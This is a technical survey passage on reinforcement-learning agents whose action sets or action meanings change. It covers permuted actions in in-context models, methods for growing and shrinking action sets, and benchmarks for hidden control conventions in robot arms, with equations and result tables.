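Renumbering the actions makes no difference on average because the software then draws a random vector for each number, so every assignment of vectors to effects is as likely as it was before. The model therefore faces the same mix of problems as in training. It starts with no knowledge of any action, so it has to try its actions to learn what they do, even if nobody has changed them. The Action Adaptive Policy had the same disadvantage when turn offsets were small.

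The argument covers new orders of familiar actions but not actions with new effects. Success on the 75 unseen actions is limited evidence that Headless-AD can handle new effects, because many of those actions have the same effects as training actions. Away from the walls, the 125 sequences produce only 25 different displacements. For example, "up, left, stay" and "left, stay, up" both move the agent one cell up and one to the left. Sinii and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a stricter test. They trained the model on actions that move the agent by 0, 1 or 3 cells in total and tested it on actions that move it by 2. Success fell slightly but stayed well above both chance and Algorithm Distillation. This is better evidence that the model can use new effects, although the new distance still lay between two familiar ones.

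### More arms, and what each part contributes

Sinii and colleagues also trained Headless-AD on bandits with 4 to 20 arms and tested it on bandits with up to 50. The training histories came from Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is Thompson sampling, Headless-AD scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50. It outperformed Algorithm Distillation, which the researchers had to train separately for each number of arms, and the gap was widest with many arms.

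In a second kind of bandit, the payout of each arm also depended on a context that changed at every step. Headless-AD matched LinUCB, the algorithm that had produced its training histories. Algorithm Distillation also matched LinUCB when there were few arms, but it failed to learn problems with more arms.

The researchers then changed one part of the model at a time. The bandit scores use the scale above, and the Darkroom scores are success rates.

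| Version | Bandits, average | Bandits, 50 arms | Darkroom, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Headless-AD | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| No list of available actions | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Random vectors that are not orthogonal | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Squared error instead of the contrastive loss | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Changing the loss hurt performance the most overall. With squared error, the bandit model tried only 2.4 arms on average, compared with 19.3 for the full model, and kept choosing a suboptimal arm. In Darkroom, it tried 70 different actions, more than the full model's 57, but performed about as well as random choice.

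The list of actions matters more in bandits than in Darkroom because each bandit is a single episode and early mistakes count towards the score. In Darkroom the model has many episodes, so it eventually encounters the actions even without the list. Orthogonal vectors prevent the model from accidentally making one action more likely when it raises the probability of another. They also limit the number of actions, since a 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 orthogonal vectors.

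None of these versions kept the same vectors throughout training, so the ablations don't show how much constantly redrawing them contributes, although the argument about renumbering depends on it. The comparison with Algorithm Distillation doesn't show this either, because the two models also differ in their outputs, loss and prompt.

### Permuted actions in later work

Permuted actions have since become a benchmark for in-context models. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a Darkroom with five actions, which can be ordered in 120 ways. Each task had one fixed order, and models trained on 108 of the orders were tested on the other 12. The paper tested Algorithm Distillation and two related methods: the Decision Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action from a record of experience, and DICP,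 which adds planning. The researchers preferentially kept learning histories that showed large and steady improvement, which improved the performance of all three methods in every environment tested, including the permuted one.

This test is much easier than the one Algorithm Distillation failed. Training covers 90 per cent of the 120 possible orders, and four trials are enough to identify any of them. Fifty actions, by contrast, have about 3 × 10^64 possible orders, so the order used in a test will almost certainly not have appeared in training. The experiment also compared filtered with unfiltered histories, which shows that filtering helps but not how much performance the models lose because of the permutation.

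Other researchers have concentrated on scale. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) used Algorithm Distillation to train a single model across several domains. According to its successor, *Vintix II* (2026), that model adapted well on its training tasks but had limited success on unseen ones. *Vintix II* instead uses the Decision Pretrained Transformer, with an output layer suited to continuous actions, and does substantially better on unseen tasks. It is designed for new tasks and variations in their parameters, and a model can do well at both without having to learn that a familiar action now has a different effect.

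*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) explains why inverted controls are a harder test than most parameter changes. If a robot becomes slightly heavier, one cautious policy can often handle both weights. But if a hidden variable c, equal to 1 or −1, multiplies every command, the right command for one value of c is exactly wrong for the other, so no policy that ignores c can do well in both cases. The paper's test suite includes both inversions and swapped control channels. It draws the hidden variables at the start of each episode and then holds them fixed.

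An agent that cannot infer the change can fail after a shuffle. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) tested three methods for very large action sets in a maze with 5⁴ = 625 actions. When the researchers shuffled the actuators without retraining, all three failed, including the two that had reached the goal before the shuffle. These agents do not adapt in context, so the result does not show whether a sequence model would have recovered.

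### When the old record stays in memory

In all the tests of in-context models above, the action meanings do not change during a task. Sinii and colleagues state that their action set remains constant throughout an evaluation. Headless-AD therefore never has to deal with a record in which the same vector has meant two different things, as it would in a within-lifetime shift.

In the corridor from cell 0 to cell 10 described earlier, the start is at cell 5 and the goal is at cell 10. Suppose a sequence model's context holds its last 100 steps, and the model has just walked to the goal 20 times, in 5 steps each. In every one of those steps, it output the vector p and moved right. Then someone swaps left and right. The model outputs p and lands in cell 4. Its context now holds 99 steps in which p moved it right and one in which p moved it left.

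If the model weighted every entry equally and followed the majority, it would keep choosing p for about 50 steps, mostly pushing against the wall at cell 0. With a memory of 1,000 steps, it would keep choosing p for about 500. A model with an empty record would need only one step to find out what p does. A real transformer doesn't have to count entries this way and may give recent ones more weight, but the example shows how a longer memory, which usually helps, can delay recovery from a very simple change.

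The old entries also contain rewards, and they show p leading to the goal 20 times. Algorithm Distillation trains models to continue successful behaviour, so a model can keep choosing p after its meaning has changed. Run and Ding call this failure "stale imitation". They distinguish it from "context inertia", in which the old record outweighs the new evidence simply because it is long, and "action-token mismatch", in which the model has the right plan but carries it out with commands whose meanings have changed. In the corridor, the agent would keep outputting p in all three cases, so telling them apart requires controlled changes to the record, such as inserting old trajectories.

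Ordinary training does little to prevent these failures. An action keeps one meaning within each learning history, so the model never has to discount an old entry to predict the next action. Run and Ding point out that a model trained on such histories may learn to keep relying on old behaviour that earned high rewards. They suggest training on pairs of records that share the same observations but differ in what the actions do. The permuted training that failed to help Algorithm Distillation differed from this proposal because each of its tests used a single order throughout.

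Deleting the old record at the moment of the change would remove the misleading entries, but it requires knowing when the change happened. It also turns the problem back into the easier one of starting afresh, so a test that clears the memory can't show whether a model can cope with stale context. Run and Ding propose to judge each item c in the context C by how much it helps now:

ν_t(c) = E[ Q_t(s, a | C) − Q_t(s, a | C without c) ]

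Q_t is the expected return under current conditions when the agent chooses its actions with the given context. A negative value means the agent would do better without the item.

In Darkroom, the entry for the step that reached the goal records both the agent's action and the goal's location. After a permutation, the recorded action is misleading but the location is still correct, so deleting the entry would force the agent to search for the goal again. With Headless-AD, if the change is announced, the software could in principle keep the record and draw new vectors for all the actions. The old entries would still show where the goal is, but their vectors would no longer belong to any available action. Sinii and colleagues did not test this, and the model has not learned to read a record that mixes two sets of vectors.

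Even a model that discounted stale entries perfectly would need time to collect new ones. In *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026), this ruled out the original plan, which was for the model to learn the effects of action embeddings by experiment. Each action immediately changed which actions were available next, so the model would never have had a chance to experiment. The model instead outputs a probability distribution over the area being explored, which allows any set of actions to be represented by its location in space.

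## Agents whose set of actions grows or shrinks

Sinii and colleagues' model, Headless-AD, could choose from larger action sets than it had trained on, but each set stayed the same while the model was using it. Chandak and colleagues studied an agent that gains actions during its life in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*. One example is a recommender system for a shop that keeps adding products. An ordinary policy network has no output for a new product. Developers can add an output with random weights, but the network then has to learn from scratch when to recommend the product, even if it closely resembles an old one.

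### Inferring actions from their effects

Chandak and colleagues assume that every action, including those the agent does not have yet, corresponds to a point in a hidden space. For a robot, the point might be the displacement that the action causes. The agent sees only labels, such as "action 12", and has to infer the points. As described earlier, nearby points have similar effects. Formally, for any two actions e_i and e_j, and in every state,

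‖P(s'|s,e_i) − P(s'|s,e_j)‖₁ ≤ ρ‖e_i − e_j‖₁

Their method, LAICA, splits the policy into two parts. The first part, β, takes the state and outputs a point in the space, which amounts to choosing an effect. The second, φ, converts that point into one of the available actions. Only φ depends on the number of actions. When new ones arrive, LAICA does the following:

1. It keeps both parts and adds parameters to φ for the new actions.
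2. The agent acts at random for a while (500 trajectories in a maze and 2,000 in the recommender tasks) and records the state before each action, the action, and the state after it.
3. A third network, the inverse dynamics model, takes the two states and estimates the point that connects them. φ then predicts the action from that point. The two train together until they can name the action the agent took.
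4. The agent holds φ fixed and improves β by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Step 3 maximises

E[log φ(a|e)] − λ KL(q(e|s,s') ‖ p(e))

Here q is the inverse dynamics model, p is a normal distribution centred on zero, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two distributions differ. Rewards do not appear, so this is supervised learning, which usually needs much less experience than reinforcement learning. A new action that changes the state in much the same way as an old one gets a nearby point, and β can use the new action in situations where β already chose that effect.

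The bound given earlier covers only the loss from lacking some actions. A second theorem adds the loss from an imperfect φ:

loss ≤ γ(ρε + δ)R_max/(1−γ)²

The inverse dynamics model and φ are used together to infer an action that might have caused a given transition. We define δ so that the KL divergence between the effects of the true action and the inferred one is at most δ²/2 in every state. In the recommender tasks γ was 0.9, so the earlier threshold of about 0.22 now applies to ρε + δ. Even with no gaps between actions, the divergence would have to stay below about 0.025 in the worst state. LAICA's training reduces the average error on the transitions in its training data, which does not ensure that the divergence stays below this limit in every state.

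The theorem defines ε through the gaps between neighbouring available actions, but its proof requires the distance from any conceivable action to the nearest available one. A robot with a hundred slightly different left turns and no right turn has tiny gaps between its actions but may perform far worse than one that can turn both ways. With the proof's definition, the loss from missing actions shrinks to zero if new actions keep arriving from every part of the action space.

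Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA in a maze and on two recommendation problems. The maze agent had eight actuators that it could switch on or off, giving 2⁸ = 256 actions. One recommendation agent chose from 1,498 video tutorials, and the other from 1,843 tools in a media editor. Each agent started with a fifth of its actions and received the rest in four batches. One baseline relearned from scratch after every batch, and another kept its policy and added outputs for the new actions.

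The better version of LAICA performed almost twice as well as both baselines on all three problems. The baseline that added outputs preserved its old policy but made little use of the new actions. However, LAICA was ahead before the first batch of new actions arrived, so part of its advantage came from learning faster with many actions. The recommendation problems used simulated users, whose behaviour was estimated from 29 million clicks on tutorials and 1.75 billion on tools.

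LAICA still needs to try new actions before it can use them well. Chandak and colleagues do not expect it to work when new actions are unrelated to old ones, as tutorials on an entirely new topic would be.

### Choosing tools from a description of what they do

In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) wanted an agent to use new actions without further training on the task. They call this zero-shot generalisation, and it is possible only if the agent gets information about the actions from another source. In their main test, a physics puzzle called CREATE, the agent places tools such as ramps and trampolines to guide a ball to a target. Before the puzzle starts, a separate simulation fires a test ball at each tool from various directions and records the ball's path.

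An encoder network condenses all the recordings of tool i into a single list of numbers, c_i. The policy then computes a score f(c_i, s) for each available tool in state s, and the agent is more likely to choose a tool with a higher score. Since the same function scores every tool, the policy can score a tool it has never used.

CREATE has 2,111 tools and 12 tasks. Jain and colleagues used about half the tools for training and kept a quarter for the final test. They also tested the method on stacking 810 shapes, on navigation with 1,024 five-step movement sequences, and on recommending 10,000 products. The method chose among unseen actions better than the alternatives did, including a policy that outputs a point in the space of actions and takes the nearest one. The researchers say that policy did poorly because distances in the space don't reflect which differences between actions matter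 for the task.

Giving the agent a random subset of the training tools in each episode made it worse with those tools but better with new ones, because it relied less on particular tools. The agent could also use kinds of tool it had never trained with, such as fans and conveyor belts, though less well than new examples of familiar kinds.

On one CREATE task, a policy trained from scratch on the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match the zero-shot agent. A policy that kept its old network but relearned the last layer needed over a million. These figures don't include the work of recording what each new tool does, which could be substantial for a physical robot.

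Language models can get similar information from text. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) sets the initial weights of a new action so that the model is about as likely to choose the action as to write its description. This is a sensible starting point if the description is accurate.

### Retaining skills as actions come and go

LAICA only has to do well with its current actions, and its tests never removed any actions. In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) also studied shrinking sets and asked whether an agent could still use its earlier sets. For example, a cleaning robot might lose its forward movement and get it back after a repair. Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

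The AACL method is similar to LAICA. For each new set of actions, the agent first takes 10,000 random steps. An encoder f converts the states before and after each step into a representation of the action, and a decoder g predicts the action from that representation. The policy then learns to output representations, which the decoder converts into actions. The decoder gains outputs when the set grows and masks the outputs for missing actions when the set shrinks.

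AACL also discourages changes to decoder weights that mattered for earlier sets. After the first set, the encoder and decoder minimise

L = −Σ log g(a|f(s,s')) + (λ/2) Σ_j Σ_k F_jk (w_k − w_jk)²

The first sum is the error in naming the actions. The second is a penalty from an existing method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and applies only to the decoder. In it, w_k is a decoder weight, w_jk is its value after set j, and F_jk estimates how much that weight mattered for set j.

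The benchmark has three environments:

- In MiniGrid, the agent crosses an empty room to a goal. With three actions it can turn left, turn right and go forward. The sets of five and seven add sideways and diagonal steps.
- In Bigfish, a fish grows by eating smaller fish. It can stay, go up or go down, then also go left and right, and finally move diagonally, for sets of three, five and nine.
- In Atlantis, the agent defends a city with cannons. It has two, three or four actions, depending on how many of the three cannons it can fire.

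The agent trains on the three sets in order of size, from smallest to largest or the reverse, and is always told which actions are available. The table shows the average return over all three sets at the end of training. For MiniGrid it also shows forgetting, the average fall in return on earlier sets after training on a new one. Negative forgetting means return on the earlier sets improved.

| Method | MiniGrid, growing: return / forgetting | MiniGrid, shrinking: return / forgetting | Bigfish, shrinking: return | Atlantis, shrinking: return |
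|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACL | 0.90 / −0.02 | 0.80 / 0.04 | 10.03 | 32,818 |
| Ordinary continued training | 0.86 / 0.03 | 0.52 / 0.39 | 3.01 | 2,913 |
| Independent training on each set | 0.81 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.26 | 1.66 | 19,541 |
| Online EWC | 0.87 / 0.02 | 0.56 / 0.34 | 1.84 | 10,083 |
| Mask (learned masks over the network) | 0.72 / −0.04 | 0.70 / −0.02 | 1.49 | 13,799 |
| CLEAR (replay of old experience) | 0.73 / 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.58 | 1.48 | 2,903 |
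| Access to all sets throughout | 0.94 | 0.94 | 24.77 | 296,949 |

AACL's lead in MiniGrid is small when the action set grows and larger when it shrinks. In the harder games, its return is far below that of the agent that always had access to every action set, at about 40 per cent of that agent's return in Bigfish and 11 per cent in Atlantis. AACL also forgets a lot in Atlantis, with a forgetting score of 0.45 compared with 0.08 for Mask.

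Shrinking the action set causes a lot of forgetting, probably because the agent's network gets no practice with the missing actions. An agent that trains with only three of its seven actions may choose the other four at the wrong moments when they return. The forgetting is surprising because the way the agent learned to cross the room with three actions would still work with all seven.

Pan and colleagues also varied the penalty. Removing it lowered the return on shrinking MiniGrid action sets from 0.80 to 0.73. Extending it to changes in the encoder gave 0.76, and penalising only changes to the encoder gave 0.71. They conclude that the encoder must stay free to change. Exploring with the previous policy instead of at random also lowered the return, to 0.67, probably because that policy favours some actions and gives the encoder a biased sample.

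### Deciding when to explore

The methods above start exploring as soon as the set changes. *Timing Optimization in Dynamic Discrete Action Space Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Li, 2026) instead lets the agent decide when to accept new actions. If it accepts them too early, it has to explore many actions it barely knows, and if it waits too long, it misses better ones.

Their agent gives each action an index, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries it more often. The agent compares the sum of these indices over two successive periods. If the sum's mean and variance have hardly changed, and a statistical test indicates that it is no longer drifting, the agent accepts the next batch of actions. In bandit problems, this reduced cumulative regret (the total reward lost by not choosing the best arm) by roughly 10 to 20 per cent relative to the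 strongest adaptive alternative. The method also did better in a treasure hunt and in simulated trading. It suits agents that can choose when to adopt new actions, such as a trading program adding order sizes, but not agents that can't delay the change, such as a robot whose wheel breaks.

de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, instead restart exploration when performance changes. Their agent, MORPHIN, uses Q-learning and keeps its value estimates, or Q-values, in a table. After every episode, a Page–Hinkley test compares the return with its running average and signals a change if the accumulated difference exceeds a threshold. The agent then explores at random again, and gradually less as it relearns.

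MORPHIN also learns faster when it is surprised. Its learning rate is

α* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + e^(−(|error| − k)))

The error is the difference between the value the agent expected and the value suggested by its latest step, and k sets how large the error must be to matter. The agent never clears its table, and a new action adds a row of zeros.

In a 9-by-9 grid, de la Rosa and colleagues moved the goal between opposite corners every 300 episodes. MORPHIN relearned the route in 136 to 175 episodes on average after each of the three changes they report. Ordinary Q-learning took 256 episodes after the first change and did not relearn the route within 300 episodes after the other two. In a second test, MORPHIN learned to use a new "jump" action, while ordinary Q-learning kept to its old route.

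However, the test on returns can't detect a new action by itself. If the agent never tries "jump", its returns stay the same, so the agent needs another way to learn that the action exists. The test can also miss changes that affect performance. In a traffic-light simulation, it detected an increase in traffic but not a later decrease, because the new rewards fell within the range of earlier rewards.

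### Why a changed set differs from a changed meaning

Run and Ding list changes in the available actions and changes in their effects under one heading, action semantics, but the two affect an agent's existing knowledge very differently. When only the set of actions changes, P(s'|s,a) stays the same for every action that the old and new sets share, whereas a remapping changes P(s'|s,a) without changing the set.

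| Change | Best possible return | Old policy | Old records of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Same or higher | Works as before | All still true |
| Removal | Same or lower | Fails only where it needs a missing action | Still true for the remaining actions |
| Permutation | Same | Can fail everywhere | False for every action that moved |

An agent that ignores a new action can still perform as well as before, but ignoring a remapping can make it fail completely. In the corridor with its start at cell 5 and goal at cell 10, suppose the agent gains an action that moves it two cells right. If it ignores the new action, it still arrives in 5 steps, though it could arrive in 3. If "left" and "right" trade places instead, the old policy never reaches the goal, even though the best route still takes 5 steps.

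Adding actions can still make performance worse for a time. Chandak and colleagues point out that an agent may at first use new actions at the wrong times. This drop comes from exploring, and the agent can avoid it by going back to its old policy. Going back doesn't help after a remapping, because the old policy itself causes the drop.

Pan and colleagues state that an action shared by two sets has the same effects and rewards in both, so their benchmark cannot test remapping. They also assume that the best policy chooses shared actions with the same probability in both sets, which is not true in general. In cell 8 of the corridor, for example, the best policy moves one cell right if it can go no further, but moves two cells to the goal when that action is available.

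A fault can change either what an action does or which actions are available, depending on the software. In the navigation experiments, the disabled turn commands stayed on the agent's list but did nothing, so their meaning had changed and the agent had to discover this by trying them. If the software had removed them from the list, only the set of actions would have changed.

### What would happen after a silent remapping

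None of these papers tests a silent remapping, but their designs indicate how each agent would respond. Suppose LAICA or AACL controls the agent in the corridor when "left" and "right" swap effects. The policy outputs the point for a rightward move, the decoder (φ in LAICA) converts it into "right", and the agent moves left. Both methods refit the decoder only when the action set changes, so they would keep making this mistake unless further reinforcement learning changed the policy.

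Telling the agent to explore again might not be enough. After the swap, the action "right" produces a leftward move, and the networks have to learn to name it correctly. They can do this in two ways:

- The encoder still gives a leftward move its old representation, and the decoder learns to convert that into "right". The policy then works again without any retraining.
- The encoder gives a leftward move the representation that used to mean a rightward one, and the decoder stays the same. The networks name every action correctly, but the policy still sends the agent the wrong way.

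The training objective does not distinguish between these solutions. AACL even favours the second, because it penalises changes to the decoder but not to the encoder. This works well when the action set grows or shrinks, but a remapping needs the opposite constraint. Freezing the encoder and refitting only the decoder would avoid the problem, since a leftward move is the same movement whichever action produces it.

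Jain and colleagues' method does not have this ambiguity, because its encoder is fixed before the agent starts the task. If a conveyor belt reversed, the agent would keep placing it according to the old recordings. Given new recordings, it could in principle use the belt correctly straight away, but someone would first have to know that the belt needed retesting.

Wu and Li's agent could take a long time to respond to a change in an old action. Suppose an action has given an average reward of 0.9 over 1,000 tries and now gives 0.1, while another action gives 0.5. If we ignore the exploration bonuses, the agent must try the first action another 1,000 times before that action's average reward falls to 0.5.

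MORPHIN is the only one of these agents that could respond to a swap of two actions without being told about it, provided the swap lowered its returns enough to trigger the test. It would then relearn its Q-values through random exploration, which is much more work than swapping two rows of the table. But MORPHIN monitors only returns, so it can't tell swapped controls from a moved goal, for which swapping the rows wouldn't help.

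LAICA and AACL already have the components to distinguish swapped actions from a moved goal. After a swap, the agent outputs "right" but moves left, and the encoder and decoder, which still use the old meanings, label the action "left". A moved goal would not cause this mismatch. Checking for the mismatch at every step could reveal the swap after one move, or after several if the movements are noisy, but neither method does this.

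## Robot arms with hidden control conventions

The agents described so far mostly chose one action from a list, but a policy for a robot arm usually outputs several numbers at every step. For example, six numbers can set how the gripper moves along and turns around each axis, and a seventh can open or close it. The physical meaning of these numbers depends on conventions that the policy and the arm's controller must share. If their conventions differ, the arm moves the wrong way and no error message appears.

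### Seven conventions

Attri divides the action interface of a robot arm into seven conventions. The table lists each convention and its possible values in ActionShift, Attri's benchmark for testing policies under unknown conventions.

| Convention | What it determines | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Channel order | Which output drives which axis | Orders of the six motion outputs |
| Sign | Which way a positive number moves the arm | + or − on each axis |
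| Scale | How far the arm moves for a given number | Seven values from 0.5 to 2 times normal |
| Target | Whether the numbers give a displacement or a destination | Relative or absolute |
| Reference frame | Whose axes the numbers refer to | The robot's base or its gripper |
| Delay | When the controller executes a command | 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps later |
| Gripper polarity | Whether a high number opens or closes the gripper | Normal or inverted |

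Order, sign and scale combine into one formula. If the policy outputs the list a, the motion along axis i is

u_i = σ_i s_i a_π(i)

Here π(i) is the index of the policy output that drives axis i, σ_i is the sign (+1 or −1), and s_i is the scale. Suppose a policy outputs (0.4, 0, −0.2) to move the gripper forwards by 0.4 and down by 0.2. If the interface swaps the first and third outputs, reverses the vertical axis and doubles its scale, the gripper instead moves backwards by 0.2 and down by 0.8, and could hit the table. To get the intended motion, the policy would have to output (0.1, 0, 0.4).

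Six outputs have 720 possible orders, 64 combinations of signs and 117,649 combinations of scales. Multiplied together, these give about 5.4 billion interfaces, not counting the other four conventions.

### Mismatches in public data and software

Attri's *ActionABI* audited 35 public robot datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and models, and found at least five incompatible conventions for the gripper alone. A gripper value of 1 means open in data from ALOHA, a two-armed robot, but close in several datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many laboratories. If a policy trained on ALOHA data controlled a robot with the opposite convention, its command to release an object would close the gripper.

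Fifteen of the audited datasets came from Open X-Embodiment, and they also differ in what their motion commands mean. According to their documentation, nine use relative displacements, three use velocities and one uses absolute destinations, although the recorded motion in that last one fits displacements better. The other two have incomplete or mismatched documentation; one stores seven numbers per action, but its documentation describes four. Conversion to a common file format replaced the channel names in all 15 with generic labels such as "motor 3", so users can no longer tell from the file which number drives which axis.

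The recordings often contain too little information to recover a lost convention. Attri's tool compares possible conventions with the recorded motion and gives no single answer if several fit about equally well. The documentation of the 35 datasets provided 139 facts to check the tool against. The tool gave a unique answer for 5 of them, all correct, a partial answer for 19 and no answer for 115. It never contradicted the documentation, but this is only weak evidence of accuracy because it gave so few answers.

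The conventions differ partly because researchers disagree about which ones work best. In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 models and ran them over 13,000 times on real robots. Relative actions did better than absolute ones. Policies that output joint angles and use flow matching, a method that turns random noise into actions, scored 88.0 on average with relative actions and 79.6 with absolute ones. Joint angles generally worked better than gripper positions on a single robot but worse when a policy had to transfer to another robot, so laboratories with different aims have good reasons to choose different conventions.

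Even "relative" has two meanings. Many policies output a chunk of future actions, and each action can be relative either to the previous one or to the arm's position at the start of the chunk. If a policy outputs 1, 2, 3 in centimeters, a controller using the first convention adds them up and moves the arm to 1, 3 and 6 cm from the start, while a controller using the second moves it to 1, 2 and 3 cm. Feng and colleagues found that measuring from the start of the chunk works better, since errors then do not accumulate from one action to the next. They trained a separate model for each convention, so their scores do not measure the effect of a mismatch between policy and controller.

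Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, measured the cost of a mismatch in scale. Many policies output normalised numbers, which software converts into commands with the formula

u_i = q01_i + z_i(q99_i − q01_i)

Here z_i is the policy's output, and q01_i and q99_i are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the commands on axis i in the training data. If these percentiles are −0.5 and 0.5, an output of 0.75 becomes a command of 0.25. If someone loads the percentiles of a related dataset, say −0.8 and 0.8, the same output becomes 0.4.

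Tai replayed recorded demonstrations in simulation with percentiles from such related datasets. In one group of tasks, the worst substitution reduced successful replays from 28 of 28 to 2. In another, it reduced them from 26 of 26 to none. When the percentiles were moved only a quarter of the way towards the wrong values, 17 of the 28 replays and 9 of the 26 still succeeded. A replay cannot be adjusted for errors as it runs, so a policy that receives the arm's current position might do better. The error is realistic because one wrong setting in a configuration file is enough to cause it.

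### The ActionShift benchmark

ActionShift has four tasks in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. The arm has to pick up a cube, push it, pull it, or stack it on another cube. Attri trained a policy for each task with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then froze it. With the normal conventions, the policies succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of episodes. Attri left out a fifth task, inserting a peg, because the policy still had no successes after 75 million training steps.

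A wrapper, a layer of software between the policy and the simulator, then applies a different convention. Neither the policy nor the adaptation method has access to this convention. The cubes, the arm and the laws of motion stay the same, so any drop in success comes from the changed convention. The oracle has access to the convention and converts each of the policy's actions into the output that produces the intended motion.

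The main tests use three groups of conventions, or splits. According to Attri's description of the data, the "seen" split uses conventions from the set declared for the experiments, and the "unseen combination" split combines the same kinds of values in ways absent from training. The "long delay" split adds a delay of 2 to 4 steps. Each success rate below comes from 600 episodes, with 100 episodes for each of two conventions under each of three random seeds.

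| Task and split | Oracle | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Picking, seen | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Picking, unseen combination | 0.995 | 0.000 |
| Picking, long delay | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Pushing, seen | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| Pushing, unseen combination | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Pushing, long delay | 0.153 | 0.000 |

The collapse also occurs in imitation learning. Attri tested Diffusion Policy, which learns by imitating demonstrations. It succeeded in 58 to 67 per cent of episodes under normal conventions and in about 0.3 per cent when the convention was hidden. The adaptation methods described next raised its success rate to between 62 and 74 per cent, as high as the oracle's.

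### Probing and updating a belief

The most successful methods place an adapter between the frozen policy and the wrapper. The adapter has a list of nine candidate conventions and gives each a probability, b[j]. These probabilities are its belief. It works as follows:

1. It outputs a small command as a probe and records how the gripper moves. It can do this up to six times, and it never opens or closes the gripper while probing.
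2. After each probe, it predicts how the gripper would have moved under each candidate. It multiplies the candidate's probability by the likelihood of the observed movement, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
3. When it stops probing, it takes the most probable candidate, i, and translates each of the policy's actions a into encode_i(a), the output that would produce a under that convention.

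For a movement o along one axis, the likelihood is proportional to

exp(−½((o − αu_j)/ς)²)

Here u_j is the command the probe would produce under candidate j, α is the fraction of a command the arm usually completes in one step, and ς is the typical size of the noise. A candidate that predicts movement in the wrong direction quickly loses probability.

Attri compared several ways to choose probes. The adapter can follow a fixed sequence, pick probes at random, or choose the probe it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Uncertainty here means entropy, −Σ_j b[j] log b[j], which is highest when all candidates are equally probable. The adapter can also skip probes and learn only from the movements it makes while attempting the task.

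Reducing entropy can waste time, because some uncertainty makes no difference to the task. Attri's own method, DualABI, therefore chooses its probes by regret, which measures how far the arm's motion would be from the intended motion:

R(b) = Σ_j b[j] · mean_k ‖decode_j(encode_i(a_k)) − a_k‖

The actions a_k are sampled from those the policy takes in the task. decode_j(encode_i(a_k)) is the motion that results if the adapter assumes convention i but the true one is j. The formula averages the error over the sampled actions and weights it by the probability of each candidate. DualABI stops probing once R(b) falls below a threshold. Attri fixed this threshold after a pilot of 48 episodes.

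For example, suppose the task is to push a cube forwards, so every sampled action is a forward movement of 1. The adapter gives the normal convention a probability of 0.6 and one other candidate 0.4. If the other candidate reverses only the wrist rotation, both conventions produce the same forward movement, so the regret is 0 and the adapter can start the task even though the convention is far from certain. If the other candidate reverses the forward axis, its error is 2 and the regret is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

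One forward probe can settle this second case. If the observed movement is 50 times as likely under the normal convention as under the other candidate, the other candidate's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.4/(0.6 × 50 + 0.4), or about 0.013, and the regret falls to about 0.03. Before the probe, the entropy was the same in both cases, so a method based only on entropy could not have identified that the first case needed no probe.

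### How much prior knowledge contributes

The table shows success at picking up the cube in the seen split.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.000 |
| Learned identifier that only observes | 0.000 |
| Belief that knows the possible fields and values | 0.458 |
| Belief over nine candidates, without probes | 0.929 |
| Belief over nine candidates, six fixed probes | 0.928 |
| Belief over nine candidates, six probes chosen by entropy | 0.987 |
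| Belief over nine candidates, DualABI | 0.983 |
| Oracle | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement comes from the list of candidates. With the list, the adapter reached 0.929 without any deliberate probes, and choosing probes by entropy added about 6 points. This is plausible, since four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of nine candidates, while identifying one of 5.4 billion takes 33.

Probing helped less on the other tasks. On cube pushing in the unseen split, the adapter scored 0.995 without probes and 0.987 with entropy-chosen probes. In the seen split, random probes lowered success at pushing by about 4 points. On cube stacking in the seen split, entropy-chosen probes gave the lowest success of any method with the list.

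DualABI needs fewer probes than a method that chooses them by entropy. Over the seen and unseen splits of picking and pushing, it used an average of 2.89 probes per episode, compared with 6.00. It also moved the arm 42 per cent less while probing and had about the same success rate, at 0.990 compared with 0.987. Probing less could matter more on a real robot, where a probe under the wrong convention can make the arm hit something.

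The belief without a list is closer to what an engineer might have in practice. It allows for outputs trading places, changing sign and so on, but doesn't specify which combinations to expect. For a given delay and target type, it scores each pairing of one output with one axis under each sign and scale, which makes 6 × 6 × 2 × 7 = 504 scores. It then finds the assignment of outputs to axes with the best total, without having to check billions of combinations one by one.

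This method could not identify the gripper's polarity from the motion of the arm. When Attri added a measurement of the fingers' positions, success at picking rose from 0.458 to 0.715. The method also failed when the target was absolute, until Attri had it hold each probe for several steps and measure the total movement. For conventions with only absolute targets, this change raised success from 0.000 to 0.790 at picking and from 0.005 to 0.722 at pushing.

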